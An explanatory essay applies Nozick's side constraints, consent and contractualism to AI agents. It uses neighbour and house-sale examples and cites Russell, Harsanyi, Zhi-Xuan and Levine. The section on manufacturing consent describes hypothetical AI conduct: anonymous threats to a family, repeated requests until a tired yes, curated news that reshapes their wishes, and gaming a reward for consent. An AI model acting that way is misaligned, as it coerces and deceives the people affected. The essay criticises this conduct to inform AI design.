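Nozick replied to Sen that rights don't belong in a ranking of what is best for society. When people exercise their rights, they settle certain facts, such as whether Albert goes to a concert, and the ranking can apply only to whatever remains open.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended the view that rights are side constraints. A person may reasonably put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Adding up everyone's gains and losses treats the street like one large person who gives up 6 to gain 10. Nozick argued that no such person exists. The neighbour has only one life, and he gets nothing in return for suffering so that other people can benefit.

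Nozick rejected what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", a view that gives rights great weight and would have an AI keep the number of violations as low as possible. He described a mob that will rampage through part of a town, killing people and burning houses, unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. Punishing him would mean fewer violations overall, but it would sacrifice him for other people's benefit. A right gives him little protection if it lapses whenever breaking it prevents more violations elsewhere.

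Suppose a gang will empty five customers' bank accounts tomorrow unless someone pays it tonight, and the AI could pay with money from a sixth customer's account. An AI that minimises rights violations would rob the sixth customer to protect the other five. An AI with a side constraint against theft wouldn't steal even to prevent more thefts, though it may warn the bank.

Critics find this paradoxical, because if violating rights is so terrible, five violations should be worse than one. Nozick's answer drew on Kant's principle that people are not merely means to other people's ends. The five customers could reply that they are not mere means either, and this argument has never been settled. The constraint also has a practical advantage for an AI. An AI that minimises violations relies on predictions about what other people will do, so a swindler could get it to rob one customer by inventing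 a threat to five.

### The utilitarian reply

Russell thinks utilitarianism's reputation for violating rights comes from a misunderstanding. Critics say a utilitarian would take a living person's organs without permission to save five others. Russell answers that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian wouldn't consider it. A utilitarian can also follow moral rules, much as a chess program uses standard openings instead of working out every move. Harsanyi held a version of this view, in which the best moral code is the one that would produce the highest total utility if everyone followed it.

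This reply protects the noisy neighbour only if the harm from fear exceeds the gain from removing neighbours. Suppose a town of 5,000 people lets its AI remove one neighbour a year, for a net gain of 4 each time. If the fear of being next harms each person by 0.001 a year, the total harm is 5 and the policy is bad, but if the fear does half as much harm, the total is 2.5 and the policy is good.

Secrecy also weakens the reply, because people don't fear a policy they have never heard of. Russell warns that a loyal robot would learn to steal undetectably, and an impartial one could take organs the same way. But the same model may handle millions of requests, so its designer has to consider what would happen if it acted this way every time, and a policy applied that often would be hard to keep secret.

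Russell adds that people, unlike machines, have rights that may conflict with a duty to help others. We can expect a robot to sacrifice itself to save a stranger, which we don't expect of a typical person. This is a good reason to ask more of Robbie than of Harriet, but it doesn't reduce what Robbie owes the family next door, because their rights don't depend on whether the robot has any.

### Small infringements and small risks

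Side constraints are hard to defend when a trivial infringement would prevent serious harm. If a child is trapped in a hot car, most people would want an AI to break the window, even though the car belongs to somebody else. Nozick largely avoided the question of whether his constraints could be broken to prevent a catastrophe. A designer who allows exceptions has to decide how much good justifies how much harm, and the AI then weighs totals again, though only in extreme cases.

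Small risks cause trouble too, as they did for written rules. Nozick considered allowing people to cross each other's boundaries as long as they paid full compensation afterwards. This works well for the car window and for many accidents, but he gave two reasons not to allow it for everything. People would fear some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated. And compensation covers only the victim's loss, whereas a seller who is free to refuse can ask for a share of the buyer's gain.

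### What consent does

Consent makes some actions permissible that would otherwise infringe a person's rights. The computer command that robs a bank customer could be identical to the one that pays the customer's gas bill, but the customer has agreed only to pay the bill. Someone who has agreed to an action usually can't complain that it wronged them, even if it was unwise or unkind.

Consent is valid only if the person is informed, agrees voluntarily, and holds the right in question. Levine, Franklin and colleagues similarly require that agreements be free from deception, manipulation and coercion in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025).

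People can give informed consent without knowing everything. If the sleepless man offers to buy the family's house, his AI needn't reveal the most he would pay, because both sides expect buyers to keep that private. But it must not lie, for example by claiming that a motorway will be built at the end of the garden. It is less clear whether the AI must mention that it has worked out from public records that the land is worth twice what the family think. Human buyers often keep such discoveries to themselves, but an AI might make them about every house in town.

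The third condition depends on who has the right to begin with. If the law lets people play music until eleven, the man has to persuade the family to stop at ten. If it requires quiet from ten, the family need his consent to hold a late party. An AI also can't ask for consent from everyone it affects. The competitors of the woman's honest business have no right to the sales they lose, and a veto would let them stop new shops from opening.

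### Buying the neighbours' house

On the street with ten complaining residents, the total of 4 means a deal is possible. If we can treat the units like money, the residents could pay the noisy neighbour 7 to leave, which would make him 1 better off and the residents 3 better off as a group. An AI that only adds up gains and losses has no reason to arrange this payment, because the total is 4 with or without it. If the AI needs his consent, it has to offer him more than 6.

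The sleepless man can buy out the family next door in the same way. Suppose their house is worth £300,000 to them and £340,000 to him, because he wants the quiet. Both sides gain at any price in between. At £320,000, each gains £20,000.

Suppose his AI first sends the family anonymous threats, until living there is worth only £200,000 to them. Splitting the difference now gives a price of £270,000. The family sign the same contract and may be relieved to get the money, but they receive £30,000 less than their home was worth to them before the threats.

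An offer gives people a new option, while a threat makes refusing worse. The family could turn down the fair offer and carry on as usual. After the threats they no longer could, so their signature wasn't voluntary.

The case is harder if the father has lost his job and the family may have to accept a low price. Many people would call a low offer exploitation. But as long as the AI had nothing to do with the job loss, the family can refuse and be no worse off than before the offer. The AI has coerced them if it got him sacked so that they would have to sell.

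### How an AI can manufacture consent

A designer might reward an AI for obtaining consent before it acts. The AI then has a reason to use whatever method is most likely to get a yes. Suppose a fair offer has a 60% chance of getting a family's signature and threats have a 90% chance. If the reward depends only on the signature, the AI threatens the family. This is specification gaming, because the signature is only a proxy for whether the family freely agreed.

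Pressure can be much gentler than a threat. Even if every request is polite, if each has a 5% chance of catching the family when they are too tired to argue, 40 requests have an 87% chance of getting at least one yes.

The AI could also change what the family want. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that you can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match. An AI that chose what the family read could show them stories about burglaries in the area and happy lives in the country, until they sincerely wanted to move. Russell believes that social media algorithms already do something like this. A program that earns rewards for clicks can learn to change its users' tastes so that it can predict what they will click on.

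A ban on influencing anyone's preferences would again be too strict because, as Russell notes, any useful robot will affect what people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that designers need to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence, but say it isn't obvious how.

One useful test is whether people would still consent if the AI explained how it had obtained their consent. The family might not mind learning that the man had paid an estate agent to describe the countryside to them, but they would probably be furious to learn that his AI had selected their news for a year. This test would catch many abuses, but someone whose outlook the AI had changed thoroughly enough might also approve of how the AI had changed it.

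A designer could also reward the AI equally for a yes or a no, as long as it asked fairly and recorded the answer. The AI would then earn no extra reward for the yes itself, but it would still be trying to grant the man's wish for quiet, which only a yes will satisfy. It would be safer to have someone with no stake in the sale ask the family, and to forbid threats and deception outright.

### Why the wisher's permission is not enough

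As in the gym case, users can't authorize an AI to take what belongs to other people. The AI needs the user's authorization for an action and the consent of everyone else whose rights the action would otherwise infringe. When there is no one else in that position, as when the man buys earplugs, his approval is enough.

People who seem to represent a bystander can't always consent for them. A landlord who has the right to sell the house next door can't agree to have his tenants frightened out of it. A bank that agrees to have its own security tested still can't give away its customers' savings.

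Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what makes a good assistant. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its role rather than simply match its user's preferences. A good assistant also respects other people's preferences and values. It might dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, and refuse if asked to do the harm itself.

### When nobody can be asked

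A family is on holiday when a pipe bursts in their house, and nobody can reach them. Their neighbour's AI could call a plumber to force the back door and turn off the water. Nearly everyone would want this, so the AI can presume that the family would consent. Doctors presume consent in the same way when they operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency.

Presumed consent is much more convincing when the action benefits the person whose rights are at stake. The AI should rely on it only when it cannot ask in time, and should do no more than the emergency requires and tell the family afterwards. Presumed consent would not justify selling the family's furniture to pay for the man's new windows, even if the family had always been generous.

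Acting on a person's informed preference, meaning what they would want if they knew the facts, becomes dangerous if the AI may do it when it could have asked. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, a patient with pneumonia who wants medicine B, which won't work, but would want medicine A if he knew the facts. Harsanyi argues that ethics should count Ron's informed preference instead of his mistaken one. This is a reasonable account of what is good for Ron, but it isn't consent. A doctor who secretly switched the pills would satisfy his informed preference while taking the decision away from him. If Ron is awake, the doctor should explain the facts and let him choose.

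Guessing what people would want also gets harder as the options become stranger. With a burst pipe, the guess is easy because the family know what water does to a carpet. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. The ants can't understand space travel, so a human council has to decide what they would want if they could. The council concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that such questions have meaningful answers.

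### Agreements people would make

Contractualism extends this reasoning from single emergencies to general rules. It holds that the right principles are those people would agree to under fair conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected by AI systems should negotiate the standards those systems follow, with different standards for different kinds of system. They doubt that any developer would have both the incentive and the ability to build a single AI that maximised humanity's combined preferences, and they fear that such an AI would concentrate power.

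They also suggest that some people should have a veto. Most users might enjoy an AI that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably reject this. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judged principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. On a simple reading, we compare people's complaints one at a time. The noisy neighbour would lose 6 from eviction, while no resident would lose more than 1 if he stayed, so he can reject the eviction however many residents there are.

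But ignoring how many people are affected can protect him too much. Suppose his music does 1 unit of harm to each of the ten residents, and turning it off would do 2 units of harm to him. He has the largest individual complaint, so he may keep playing, although the residents suffer 10 units of harm in total. Many people would find that unfair, and contractualists disagree about how to take numbers into account.

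Levine and colleagues offer a more detailed proposal, called resource-rational contractualism. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate, but this is usually too slow and expensive. They suggest that an AI should choose between cheaper substitutes, such as following an established rule or simulating the negotiation. In one version of the theory, the ideal agreement is the arrangement x that maximises

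Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with no agreement. The AI picks the method whose expected result is best after subtracting the cost of using it. Multiplying only makes sense if nobody loses, because two losses would multiply to a positive number. With that condition, the man's AI can't evict the family for his benefit, since they would lose.

The result depends heavily on which situation counts as "no agreement". In the fair house sale, each side gains £20,000, and the product is 400 if we count in thousands of pounds. Once the threats have made the family miserable, each side gains £70,000 compared with that situation, and the product is 4,900. An AI that measured gains from there would rate the coerced sale more than twelve times as highly as the fair one. The AI has to measure gains from the family's position before it did anything to them.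 Even then, people with poor alternatives tend to get worse bargains.

Simulated negotiation can improve on a rule when the rule hinders everyone it affects. Levine and colleagues describe a town that requires quiet after 10 p.m., where the hosts of a New Year's Eve party have invited all the affected neighbours. If the neighbours all agreed to a late night, an AI that knew this could recognise that an exception was justified.

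Researchers tested the idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a common rule. In one, the agent needed a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody could reach. Breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved in half the cases, and only the rule-breaker in the other half. Models told to follow rules did well when only the rule-breaker would gain, but poorly when everyone would. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right, but wrote the most text. Models told to choose a method to suit the situation came in between.

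Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and counted the contractualist answer as correct. The experiment therefore shows that models can reproduce contractualist reasoning when told to, but not that the file's owner would have agreed. The researchers acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of cases.

They also want to limit how far users can steer their agents, so that no agent can severely harm others or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. The limit on severe harm would protect the family and the bank's customers. But taken literally, the limit on obstructing other agents would forbid an agent from booking the last place in a gym class.

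Dworkin raised a more basic objection to an earlier contractualist theory in the 1970s, which was that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and so can't bind people as a real one does. The objection is especially strong when the man's AI simulates the family's side of a negotiation that he wants to win. Levine and colleagues suggest giving each party a separate AI to argue for it, and bringing in real people when a situation is new and involves many people. The simulation might predict that the family would accept £320,000, but they might refuse because a grandfather planted the garden. If the man's AI can ask them, it should accept that answer.
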